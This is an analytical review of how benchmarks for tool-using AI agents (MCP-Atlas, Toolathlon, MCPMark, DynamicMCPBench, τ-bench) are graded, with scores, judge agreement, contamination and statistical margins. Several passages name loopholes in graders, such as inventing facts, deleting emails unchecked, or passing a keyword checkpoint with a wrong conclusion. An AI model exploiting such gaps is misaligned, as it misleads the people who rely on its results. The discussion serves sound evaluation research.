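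The judge checks whether the answer contains each claim, but it isn't instructed to deduct points for anything else, including false statements. An agent can give the right campground and elevation, invent a free shuttle bus, and still get full marks. Bandi and colleagues include a category for invented facts when they diagnose failures, but they diagnose only failed tasks, so we don't know how many passing answers include something false.

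The claims used for scoring stay the same when the facts they describe change. If a visitor centre starts opening at ten instead of nine, an agent that looks up the new hours is marked wrong, while one that recalls the old hours from its training data is marked right.

*DynamicMCPBench* repeated recorded tool calls on 113 live servers, and only 33% of the 938 calls that completed gave an identical result. The share was 90% for software development tools but 19% for science and health. Some of the changes were probably trivial, such as search results in a different order. MCP-Atlas's experts also tried to choose stable facts, so their claims should last longer than these figures suggest.

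The judge can't distinguish answers an agent looked up from answers it memorised in training. A published abstract or the details of a museum object could easily be in a model's training data, unlike a database that has always been private. Running each model once without tools, as Ye and colleagues did for ToolHop, would show how much of its score comes from memory.

The lists can also contain mistakes. Bandi and colleagues say that an automated system suggested some claims, which people then reviewed, and that an agent can satisfy some claims only by reading an ambiguous request in a particular way. Even a perfect agent might therefore score below 100%. Bandi and colleagues don't estimate how far below, but they have published the claims for 500 tasks, so other researchers could check.

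### Grading by program

For many tasks, an agent's final answer isn't enough to show whether it succeeded. An agent asked to move a meeting can say that it did when it didn't. A program can check by reading the calendar after the agent has finished.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, do this for every task in their benchmark, usually called Toolathlon. In one task, the agent has to mark students' programming homework:

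1. **Set-up.** A script fills an email inbox with homework submissions and creates a course in Canvas, a system that universities use to manage classes. Both run on the researchers' own machines, so every agent starts from the same state.
2. **The agent's work.** The agent has to find the emails, download the Python files and run them. It gives each student 10 if the program is correct and 0 otherwise. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest version counts.
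3. **The check.** The checker compares the final state with the correct one, so here it needs the grade recorded for each student.

An agent fails if it writes a convincing summary but never records the grades, or if it marks a student's first attempt when the latest version deserves a different grade. Its method doesn't affect the score, so it can run the files one at a time or write a script to run them all.

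The checker can find only the errors its author planned for. If the checker reads only the grades, an agent could also delete the students' emails and still pass.

Some of Toolathlon's checkers look up the correct answer when they run. For a question about NVIDIA's current shareholders, the checker gets the latest list and compares it with the agent's. This keeps the answer key current, although an agent could still fail unfairly if the data changed between its lookup and the checker's.

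*MCP-Universe*, by Luo, Shen and colleagues, covers six areas, including navigation, finance and 3D design. It has three types of check. One tests whether the answer has the required format, another compares it with facts that don't change, and the third fetches current values for things like flight prices. According to VentureBeat's *MCP-Universe benchmark shows GPT-5 fails more than half of real-world orchestration tasks*, the researchers decided against an LLM judge because its knowledge is fixed while some of the tasks use real-time data. That reason doesn't rule out a judge that is given the current price along with the answer.

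*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on tasks where the agent has to create, change or delete data as well as read it. The tasks use GitHub, Notion, a web browser, a database and ordinary files. The programs that check the results average 210 lines of code. An AI agent drafts each checker, then an expert completes the task and corrects the checker until it matches the instructions. The expert also changes the final result in various ways to test whether the checker still separates correct results from incorrect ones. This step is especially useful because the expert's correct solution alone would not expose a checker that passes everything.

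A program can check a result exactly only if the task clearly defines that result. MCPMark's instructions average 289 words, partly to spell out the expected result. Li and colleagues think such detailed instructions do too much of the agent's planning for it. Their own requests are shorter and leave the agent to work out the details from existing data. For example, an agent adding job applicants to a Notion database has to infer the format from the entries already there. Such requests are more like real office work, but a reasonable result is more likely to fail because the checker's author expected something else.

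The best scores in 2025 were low:

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | GPT-5, 43.7% | GPT-5 with more reasoning, 44.2% (November 2025) |
| MCPMark | GPT-5, 52.6% | – |
| Toolathlon | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38.6% | GPT-5.4, 54.6% (March 2026) |

The later Toolathlon score comes from the leaderboard for *The Tool Decathlon*. All of these models are older than the best ones available now, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

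MCP-Universe's success rates aren't comparable with MCP-Atlas's pass rates, because an agent usually has to satisfy every check to succeed on an MCP-Universe task. On the MCP-Universe leaderboard, Luo and colleagues also report an average evaluator score, which gives credit for each check an agent passes. GPT-5 had an average evaluator score of 62.8% and a success rate of 44.2%.

A program scores the same result the same way every time, but an agent's results still vary between runs. Over four runs of each MCPMark task, GPT-5 solved 68.5% of the tasks at least once but only 33.9% every time. Wu and colleagues also found that most failed runs ended normally, without a crash or other obvious problem, so the failure showed only when the program checked the result. More than 80% of the failures by GPT-5 with high reasoning effort were of this kind.

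### When the checker is wrong

A program applies its rules consistently, but the rules themselves can be wrong. The best evidence comes from similar benchmarks outside the MCP group.

In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line tasks, released corrections to 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the agents its developers retested then scored higher, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%. Agents had therefore been failing some tasks because of faults in the tasks themselves, not all of which were in the checkers. Version 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks, changing instructions, environments and checkers that were unreliable or didn't match the task. It also removed eight tasks, two of them because of unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

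OSWorld tests how well agents operate a computer. XLANG, the research group behind it, fixed more than 300 problems in the benchmark, including ambiguous instructions, unreliable grading and websites whose structure had changed.

MCPMark and Toolathlon may have fewer faults because their developers checked them thoroughly. Wu and colleagues rechecked every task that no model had solved. This is a good way to find checkers that are too strict, but it misses those that are too lenient, because agents pass the tasks they grade and nobody has a reason to recheck them.

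### DynamicMCPBench: scoring what the tools did

Writing a checker by hand takes hours. *DynamicMCPBench* describes a way for language models to do most of the work, starting from a recording of an agent that has already completed the task:

1. **Invent a goal.** A model reads the descriptions of some live MCP servers and makes up a realistic request.
2. **Record a solution.** An agent carries out the request on the live servers, and the system saves its tool calls and their results.
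3. **Extract the requirements.** A different model turns the recording into *checkpoints*. Most require a call to a certain tool, or to one of several equivalent tools. Others require a certain value to appear in a result. The model can also list forbidden actions, such as deleting a record, and the order in which some steps must happen.
4. **Test the task.** A program checks the original recording against the checkpoints and discards the task if the recording fails.

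Agents then attempt the task in a replay, where results come from the recording instead of the live servers. This keeps the test repeatable, but a call with no close match in the recording returns an error, so an agent that finds a completely new solution will fail.

In one task, the user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google, using the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and a year of share prices. There are six checkpoints:

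| Checkpoint | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Get ticker information for all three companies | Yes |
| Get quarterly earnings | Yes |
| Get a year of prices, with either of two tools | Yes |
| Get yearly balance sheets | Not directly |
| Get yearly income statements | Not directly |
| Mention the three companies, "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet" in the final message | Partly |

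The third checkpoint shows the method at its best because it accepts either of two tools that do the same job. The fourth and fifth are harder to justify. They require the yearly statements that the recorded agent happened to get. These are useful for judging financial health, but an agent that got exactly the data the user listed would fail.

The last checkpoint conflicts with the paper's statement that it never grades the final answer. It is also weak because the agent only has to use the right words, so it could call the weakest of the three companies the strongest and still pass.

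Because 88% of the tasks only read data, the program mostly checks whether the agent called certain tools and got certain values. The paper calls what it scores "effects", though that word suggests changes such as a new file or a sent message. About 84% of the tool checkpoints accept only one tool, which leaves agents much less freedom than MCP-Atlas's claims do.

The researchers tested 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 servers. An agent got credit for a task only if it succeeded in three separate attempts. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51% of the tasks, and 31% were not solved by any model. Success fell from 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools to 13% on those that needed five or more. The test included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini but none of the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it doesn't show the limits of what agents could do in 2026.

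Human reviewers then checked the program's verdicts on one of the models:

| | Reviewer passed it | Reviewer failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Program passed it | 488 | 26 |
| Program failed it | 230 | 231 |

The reviewers agreed with 95% of the program's passes but only half of its failures. Overall, they passed 74% of the attempts and the program passed 53%, so the published scores could be far too low. The paper describes them as lower bounds. A more serious problem is that the ranking may also be unfair, because a model that tends to solve problems in unusual ways would lose more points than one that works like the recorded agents. The review covered only one model, so it can't show whether the ranking is affected.

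The paper also reports that 104 of the 750 tasks failed against their own recordings when the researchers retested them, because the models had written those tasks before the fourth step became compulsory. Removing them raised every model's score by about six points but did not change the models' ranking.

Some models did much better on tasks that a model from their own family had helped to create. GLM-5.1 solved 72% of those and 46% of the rest. Other models did worse on their own family's tasks, and the average difference was close to zero. Without its family's tasks, GLM-5.1 would have dropped from second place to third.

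Replay also makes it easier to test discovery by running the same tasks with different tool lists. MiniMax M3 solved 44% of a sample of 150 tasks with a short list that included the tools it needed. It solved 36% with all 1,168 tools in the prompt and 24% with the eight tools that a retriever ranked highest, so a bad shortlist lowered its score more than a very long list did.

Part of that damage comes from the scoring, though. The retriever included all the required tools for only 48% of the tasks, and an agent can't pass the remaining tasks if the checkpoints require a tool it doesn't have. An agent that used a general web search instead might satisfy the user and still fail.

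### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can verify | Human work per task | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings (MCP-Bench) | Roughly, how good the answer and the agent's work are | Not published | Ratings that depend on the judge |
| Claims (MCP-Atlas) | Facts in the final answer | 4.6 hours | Passes an answer that has a wrong or invented fact |
| Final state (MCPMark) | Files, records and other results | 3–5 hours | Fails a valid result that the checker doesn't allow for |
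| Final state or live values (Toolathlon) | The same, plus current facts | 4–6 hours, plus about 5 for each round of review | The same |
| Recorded effects (DynamicMCPBench) | Tool calls and the values they returned | Little, because models build the tasks | Fails a valid solution that differs from the recording |

Only *DynamicMCPBench* has measured how often its verdicts are wrong in each direction. The errors listed for the other methods follow from how those methods work and, for the final-state checks, also from the corrections to Terminal-Bench.

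Bandi and colleagues argue that scoring by claims makes a large benchmark possible because nobody has to write a checking program for each task. The reported hours don't clearly support this, since an MCP-Atlas task takes about as long to create as an MCPMark task, though the two teams may have counted their hours differently. MCP-Atlas took about 4,600 hours in all, compared with roughly 500 for MCPMark's 127 tasks. MCP-Atlas may be larger because it had more funding, as it comes mainly from Scale AI, which specialises in hiring people to produce data.

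Scoring by program is cheaper to run. MCP-Atlas needs about 4,700 calls to the judge for each model it tests, while a program needs none. A team that tests a new version of its agent every day would notice that difference, and would also benefit from a checker that always gives the same output the same score.

Scoring by claims works well for questions, where the agent only has to give an answer and can word it in many ways. Checking the final state with a program is better when the agent has to change something. If the camper asks the agent to book a site in Yosemite and report the price, a good test needs a program to confirm the booking and a claim to check the price.

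## What current scores show and how reliable they are

In May 2026, Bandi and colleagues reported results for 20 models on all 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks. Meta's Muse Spark came first, passing 82.2% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed 78.2%, while the average for all 20 models was 65.4%. OpenAI's o3 Pro, a model from 2025, passed 44.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 40.2%.

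### Newer models

Scale AI, the company behind most of the benchmark, has since added more models to its leaderboard. These were the top ten:

| Model | Pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | ±1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | ±2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | ±2.10 |
| Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | 84.5% | ±2.25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.2% | ±2.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | ±2.30 |
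| Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% | ±2.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.3% | ±2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | ±2.40 |
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | ±2.30 |

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) presents it as a model built for agentic tasks. Meta's evaluation report credits the model's MCP-Atlas results, including the 88.1% score, to Scale AI, so Meta did not measure that score itself.

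The newest model on the leaderboard is Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released a few weeks before Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The leaderboard has no scores for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists six tests on which Opus 5.5 did well, and MCP-Atlas isn't among them. The six were only a selection, so the omission may not mean that Anthropic has lost interest in the benchmark.

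Scale AI's page gives three different top scores: 88.1% in the list of models, 83.6% in the summary at the top, and 62.3% in the written findings. The last score, for Claude Opus 4.5, is from before Scale changed its method.

A high rank on MCP-Atlas doesn't mean a model is equally strong at everything. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Muse Spark 1.1 beat GLM-5.2's score of 77.8% on MCP-Atlas by ten points, but the two models tied on a general index of model ability. Muse Spark 1.1 may be better at using tools than at other work.

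### Is the test close to its ceiling?

Faults in the claim lists matter for ranking the best models, because the top ten are within 5.9 points of each other. Muse Spark 1.1 failed only about 119 tasks, and the faults may make some of those impossible to pass.

A stricter pass mark would leave more room for improvement. The original Muse Spark passed 82.2% of tasks when an answer needed a coverage of 0.75, but 71.2% when it needed 0.9. Changing the pass mark also reorders the models. GPT-5.4 falls from seventh place at 0.75 to eleventh at 0.9. At 0.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes first, and GPT-5.5 rises from sixth to second. GPT-5.5 evidently gives many partly correct answers, so its rank depends on how much credit those answers get.

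Bandi and colleagues emphasise that the rankings at 0.5 and 0.75 are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.965 (1 would mean identical). That correlation covers all 20 models, so it is weak evidence for the order of the top six, whose scores are close enough for small changes to reorder them. A stricter pass mark would also make mistakes in the claim lists matter more, since one faulty claim on a short list would be enough to fail a good answer.

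### Why agents fail

For every failed attempt, Bandi and colleagues had a language model choose the main cause from eleven options. Four concern tool calls:

- choosing a tool that can't do the job
- giving the right tool the wrong parameters
- answering from memory without calling any tool
- failing to adapt after an error

The other seven are misunderstanding the task, ignoring a stated condition, stopping too early, misreading a result, combining correct results wrongly, using faulty logic and inventing a fact. These seven account for 63.3% of the failures, and errors in tool calls account for the other 36.7%. Choosing the wrong tool accounts for only 9.0%.

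The average model failed about 35% of MCP-Atlas tasks, and choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of failure in roughly 3% of all attempts. Better tool selection would therefore raise scores only slightly, partly because the tool lists are short.

o3 Pro is unusual in that it called no tool at all in 40.1% of its failures. It failed about 555 tasks, so this happened in roughly 220 of them, more than a fifth of the benchmark. If it had passed those tasks at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored about 57% instead of 44.5%.

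The low score may therefore reflect o3 Pro's default behavior more than its skill at using tools. Scale AI adds no system prompt, so o3 Pro gets no instruction that it must use the tools. Adding one sentence of instruction might fix many of these failures, although nobody has published that test. This matters to anyone deciding whether to build a product on o3 Pro, because a developer can easily add the instruction.

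Among newer models, a smaller share of failures comes from stopping early and a larger share from combining results wrongly, such as averaging the wrong column of a correctly fetched table. This looks like progress, since an agent has to finish its search before it can misuse the results. Because the total number of failures is shrinking, the larger share doesn't mean that newer models are worse at combining results.

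In the first version of the MCP-Atlas paper, wrong answers based on correct tool calls made up 11.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and only 5.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. But Opus 4.5 failed far fewer tasks (377, compared with 966 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), so it gave fewer of these wrong answers, about 41 compared with about 53.

### How far to trust the diagnosis

The diagnosing model reads the task, the expert's reference solution, the agent's trajectory and final answer, and the claims that the answer missed. It then has to pick one of the eleven causes, none of which covers a faulty task, so it attributes the failure to the agent even if a claim is wrong or the judge misread the answer.

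The categories also overlap. In the advertising task, GLM-4.5 found the paper's abstract, then looked for the campaigns in a server called Memory, which stores notes. When they weren't there, it told the user it couldn't find them. The data was in Notion, which GLM-4.5 had the tools to search. Bandi and colleagues described this as choosing the wrong tool, but it also fits their later definition of stopping too early, in which the agent finds one half of the answer and gives up on the other. The choice of label determines whether the failure counts toward the 36.7% or the 63.3%.

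In the first version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed the failures using four categories instead of eleven. Its diagnoses matched the majority view of three human reviewers on 78 of 100 failed tasks. Agreement on the exact cause is probably lower with eleven categories, unless the newer diagnosing model is much better.

That version also attributed 56.7% of failures to tool use, compared with 36.7% now. Some of the drop may be real improvement, because the earlier study tested 13 older models. But the harness, the diagnosing model and the categories also changed, so the two figures can't show how much models improved.

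The reference solution could bias the diagnosis too. If an agent looks for an elevation on the web and the expert used a map server, the diagnosing model may label the web search as the mistake. Bandi and colleagues instruct the model to treat the expert's solution as only one way of finding the evidence, but they acknowledge that the labels may still favour the expert's route. None of this affects the pass rate, which depends only on the answer.

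Some labels are more reliable than others. A program can count o3 Pro's calls to check whether it made any, but deciding whether an agent misunderstood a task or merely stopped early takes judgment.

### Three judges

To test the grading, Bandi and colleagues had three models from different companies judge the same answers. These are the pass rates for the top six models, with ranks in brackets:

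| Model | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% (1) | 79.1% (1) | 79.6% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% (2) | 75.1% (3) | 74.5% (5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% (3) | 75.8% (2) | 76.4% (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% (4) | 73.3% (4) | 74.8% (4) |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% (5) | 72.8% (5) | 75.2% (3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% (6) | 72.0% (6) | 71.9% (6) |

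For each of the 20 models, the highest and lowest scores from the three judges differ by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Much of the difference comes from some judges being stricter overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose verdicts produce the headline scores, gave the highest score to all but two of the models, and the average score it gave was 3.1 points above GPT-5.4's. A judge that is equally strict with every model lowers the scores without changing the ranking.

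Claude Opus 4.7 ranks between second and fifth depending on the judge, because several models have similar scores. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 1.9 points separate second place from fifth, or about 19 tasks out of 1,000. Muse Spark ranks first with all three judges, which makes its lead in the May study more convincing.

The judges also show no sign of favouring their own companies' models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave Claude Opus 4.7 the lowest scores of the three. After adjusting for how high each judge's scores were overall, none gave its own company's models more than about 0.3 extra points on average. MCP-Bench has no comparable test of its judge.

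However, three judges can agree and still be wrong. They all used the same claims and grading instructions, so an error in either would affect all of them. The first version of the paper used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge. It agreed with the majority of three people on 78% of verdicts in a sample of 100 tasks.

Bandi and colleagues recommend always naming the judge when reporting a pass rate, and allowing for differences of two to five points between judges. By that standard, a model that scores 79% with one judge and a model that scores 76% with another may be equally good.

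### Public and private tasks

Scale AI published 500 of the 1,000 tasks and kept the other 500 private. A developer could train a model on the published tasks, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web with other data. Because of this *contamination*, the model's score on the public tasks might overstate its ability.

Scale AI's page gives each model's score on all the tasks and on the public half. The halves are the same size, so the private score follows from the other two:

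$$\text{private}=2\times\text{all}-\text{public}$$

| Model | Public | Private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 9.6 |
| o3 Pro | 48.8% | 40.2% | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 71.2% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 75.8% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 77.4% | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark | 82.4% | 82.0% | 0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.0% | 64.8% | −0.8 |

Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public tasks, by an average of 5.6 points across all 20. This looks suspicious, but the public tasks may just be easier. Scale matched the two halves on features such as servers and the number of tool calls, but that doesn't guarantee that they are equally hard. For example, one half could have more four-claim tasks, which are easier to pass than three-claim tasks. Since every model does the same tasks, an easier half would raise nearly all the scores on it.

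Splitting the tasks at random could also easily produce a gap of five points in either direction for a model that passes about 75% of them. GPT-5.4's gap is too large to be explained by chance alone, but it is the largest of 20, so chance may have inflated it.

The pattern across models doesn't fit contamination very well either. o3 Pro has one of the biggest gaps, although OpenAI released it in June 2025, probably before the tasks were public. If training on the public tasks were the cause, OpenAI's newer models should have much larger gaps than o3 Pro, and they don't. OpenAI's six models have an average gap of 8.4 points, compared with 4.4 for the other 14, so the public tasks may suit the way OpenAI's models work.

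A small gap doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination, because a model trained on both halves would have no gap. This is a concern for Muse Spark because Meta has ties to Scale AI, which holds the private tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, and that Alexandr Wang, who built Scale, now runs Meta's AI unit. There is no published evidence that anyone at Meta has used the private tasks, and Kimi K2.5, which has no reported connection to Scale, has an even smaller gap. Still, neither Meta nor Scale can settle the question alone, but an independent organisation with its own unpublished tasks could.

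A better test for contamination would be to write new tasks, use older models to check that they are as hard as the public ones, and see which newer models score lower on the new tasks.

### How much is chance

A benchmark is a sample of all the tasks that its designers could have written, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, the 95% margin is approximately

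$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a pass rate of 80% and 1,000 tasks, this is $1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/1000}=0.025$, or 2.5 points. With 100 tasks it is 7.8 points.

| Tasks | Margin at 80% | Benchmark of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 | LiveMCPBench, Toolathlon |
| 250 | ±5.0 | MCPVerse |
| 500 | ±3.5 | Public half of MCP-Atlas |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | MCP-Atlas |

Halving a benchmark's margin of error takes four times as many tasks. At 4.6 hours of expert work per task, reducing MCP-Atlas's margin from 2.5 points to 1.25 would take another 13,800 hours.

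Bandi and colleagues calculate their margins with a *bootstrap*. They draw 1,000 tasks at random from the 1,000 they have, allowing repeats, and work out the pass rate. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the margin from the middle 95% of the pass rates. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the margin is 2.5 points, nearly the same as the formula's result.

Scale AI's leaderboard uses these margins to set its official ranks. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire range lies above its own. Muse Spark 1.1, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3 therefore tie for first. GLM-5.3's range ends at 86.35%, just above the 86.15% where Muse Spark 1.1's begins.

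The rule is cautious, because two ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is probably real. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, leads GLM-5.3 by 3.9 points. The margin of error on that difference would be about 2.9 points if the two models had done separate sets of tasks, so the lead is probably more than luck.

It is possible to be more precise because the models do the same tasks. Only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails affect the difference between them. Muse Spark 1.1 passed about nine more tasks than Fable 5.1. If $b$ is the number that only Muse Spark 1.1 passed and $c$ the number that only Fable 5.1 passed, the lead stands out from chance when

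$$\frac{|b-c|}{\sqrt{b+c}}>1.96$$

The nine-task lead over Fable 5.1 would be statistically significant only if the two models got different results on no more than about 21 tasks. Each model failed well over 100, so they would have to have failed almost exactly the same ones. That is unlikely, so the lead is probably too small to be meaningful. Anyone with the results for individual tasks could quickly check this.

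These margins of error account for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not for problems that affect many tasks at once, such as a lenient judge, an unsuitable harness or a search service outage.

### The same model in a different harness

A benchmark's harness can have a large effect on scores. On ToolBench, a different search method raised ChatGPT's pass rate by almost 25 points. Scale AI provided another example in April 2026 when it switched MCP-Atlas to a newer judge model, let agents retry after temporary tool errors, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls.

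| Model | First version | After the changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 |
| o3 Pro | 43.6% | 44.5% | +0.9 |

Changes to a harness can reorder models as well as raise their scores. After such changes, Claude Opus 4.5 went from eight points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro to half a point behind, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 Pro went from almost level to 15 points apart.

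The turn limit probably explains some of this. In 20 turns, an agent that makes five calls per turn can make 100 calls, while one that makes a single call per turn can make only 20. Scale wanted to treat both styles equally, but it made all three changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The models' reasoning settings may also have changed. The first version tested o3 Pro with high reasoning effort, and the later one used the model's default setting.

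Reasoning settings also differ between models on the current leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.7 ran at maximum effort and GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting, while the bottom two models, o3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at their default settings. This may have lowered their scores, but it can't fully explain their low rankings, because GLM-5.1 also ran at its default and came fifth.

In the first version of the study, one simple client program ran every model. Bandi and colleagues now use each company's recommended way of calling tools where there is one. This is closer to how developers use the models, but the harness is no longer the same for every model, so a score on the current leaderboard describes a model combined with its maker's tool interface. The limit of 100 calls causes a few failures, mostly on long tasks with many tool errors, though Bandi and colleagues found no sign in internal tests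 that raising it would change the ranking.

The leaderboard scores also date from different times. The 20 models from the May study still have the same scores, while Scale added Muse Spark 1.1 in the summer and Fable 5.1 later. The services behind the tools kept changing during that period. If 20 tasks had become impossible by September, a model tested then could score up to two points lower than it would have in May, a difference almost as large as the sampling margin.

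This problem doesn't affect tasks that use tools for storing data, such as databases and documents, because Scale loads the same fixed data for every test. The date matters more for tasks that depend on a web search or other outside services. Rerunning an older model whenever a new one joins the leaderboard would show how much those services had changed.

### When companies report their own scores

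Companies also publish MCP-Atlas scores with their new models, but they don't always use Scale's harness. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*, a collection of published scores from June 2026, warns that figures from different companies aren't directly comparable. It lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 83.3%. Both scores match Scale's leaderboard to the decimal, so they may come from the same runs.

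A table from Z.AI, the maker of GLM, is a better example of the problem. According to CodingFleet, Z.AI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 77.0%, only 0.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.8, which implies about 77.8% for Opus. Scale's leaderboard gives Opus 82.2%, 4.4 points ahead of GLM-5.2. Z.AI's own model has nearly the same score in both, but Opus's score is more than four points lower in Z.AI's table.

This doesn't have to be deliberate. Engineers know their own model's quirks and can adjust prompts and tool definitions to suit it, but they know less about a competitor's model and have less reason to adjust for it. Meta acknowledges in its evaluation report that its agent test set-up may not bring out the best in other companies' models. For coding and agentic benchmarks, it uses those companies' own published results where they exist and runs the tests itself otherwise. This is fairer to competitors,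 but it puts scores from several harnesses in the same table.

Some comparisons change the model and the harness together. Tenten, a developer blog, reports that Muse Spark 1.2 scored 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 76.2% for version 1.1. The newer model ran in Muse Code, Meta's own coding agent, and the older one in a basic agent called mini-swe-agent, so readers can't tell from the two scores how much of the 6.7-point gain came from the model. In the same chart, Claude Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The comparison may be useful to a customer who plans to use each model with its maker's agent, but a researcher can't rely on it to determine which model is better at using tools.

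Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 on Toolathlon-Verified, which has 108 tasks like the original Toolathlon but substantially revises many of them to correct errors and make the grading more reliable. Scores on the new version can't be compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 38.6% on the original in 2025, because the corrections alone could raise a model's score, as they did for most of the agents retested on the corrected Terminal-Bench.

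## How broad benchmarks compare with single-domain ones

Narrow benchmarks often include things that MCP-Atlas and MCP-Bench leave out, such as a customer to talk to and company rules to follow.

### τ-bench: a customer and a rulebook

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. The agent works for either an online shop or an airline, and a task goes like this:

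1. **Briefing.** The agent gets the company's written policy and its tools. By the count of Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, there are 13 tools for the shop and 12 for the airline. About half of them look things up, and the others change the database, for instance by cancelling a booking.
2. **Conversation.** A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions about what the customer wants. The agent asks questions, looks up records and makes changes.
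3. **Check.** A program compares the final database with the correct one. In some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts.

The airline's database has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. All of them are made up, so no outside service can change the right answer.

Many of the tasks are hard because of the policy. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the airline. An agent may offer a certificate for a delayed flight only after changing or cancelling the reservation. A customer who complains about a delay but keeps the booking should get nothing, so an agent that tries too hard to please will fail.

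### pass^k

Many customers bring the same problem to a company, and its agent should get it right every time. τ-bench therefore reports *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c_t$ of $n$ runs of task $t$, and there are $m$ tasks, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\binom{c_t}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

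On a task that it solves in three of four runs, an agent gets 75% for $k=1$, 50% for $k=2$ and nothing for $k=4$.

If an agent has an 80% chance at every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass^4 is $0.8^4=0.41$, or 41%. But an agent that always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 80%, and its pass^4 is 80% too. Real agents fall between these extremes:

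| Agent and tasks | One attempt | All attempts, if every task were equally hard | All attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shop, 8 attempts | 61% | 2% | about 25% |
| GPT-5.2, bank, 4 attempts | 25.5% | 0.4% | 9.3% |

The second row uses figures Sierra published for a newer version of the benchmark. Both agents were much more consistent than the equal-difficulty calculation predicts, which means they solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Even so, each agent's success rate fell by more than half when it had to repeat its successes.

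Broad benchmarks can report pass^k as well. GPT-5's 33.9% on MCPMark, for tasks that it solved in all four runs, is a pass^4.

### τ²-bench: the customer has tools too

In 2025, Barres and colleagues added a telecoms company, where the customer has a simulated phone that the agent can't operate. If mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to find the cause and talk the customer through turning airplane mode off.

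Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small phone faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, one or more that fix it, and a test of whether the phone works afterwards. Combining faults from 15 groups gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program confirms that each task has a working solution before any agent tries it. MCP-Atlas needs hours of expert work per task for similar assurance, but Barres and colleagues could automate this check only because all their tasks take place in a small environment they had already programmed.

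They also let the agent control the phone itself, to measure how much of the difficulty came from the customer. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. MCP-Bench and MCP-Atlas can't detect this kind of weakness, because their agents get one message and can't ask anyone questions. Bandi and colleagues list multi-turn clarification as future work.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Annotators who read 100 airline conversations found customer errors in 47, and in 13 the error made the task impossible. The telecoms customer made errors in 8 of 50 conversations, 3 of which made the task impossible. Its error rate was lower because the phone's tools limit what it can do. An agent can therefore fail τ-bench because of a customer's error, just as it can fail a live benchmark because a service is down.

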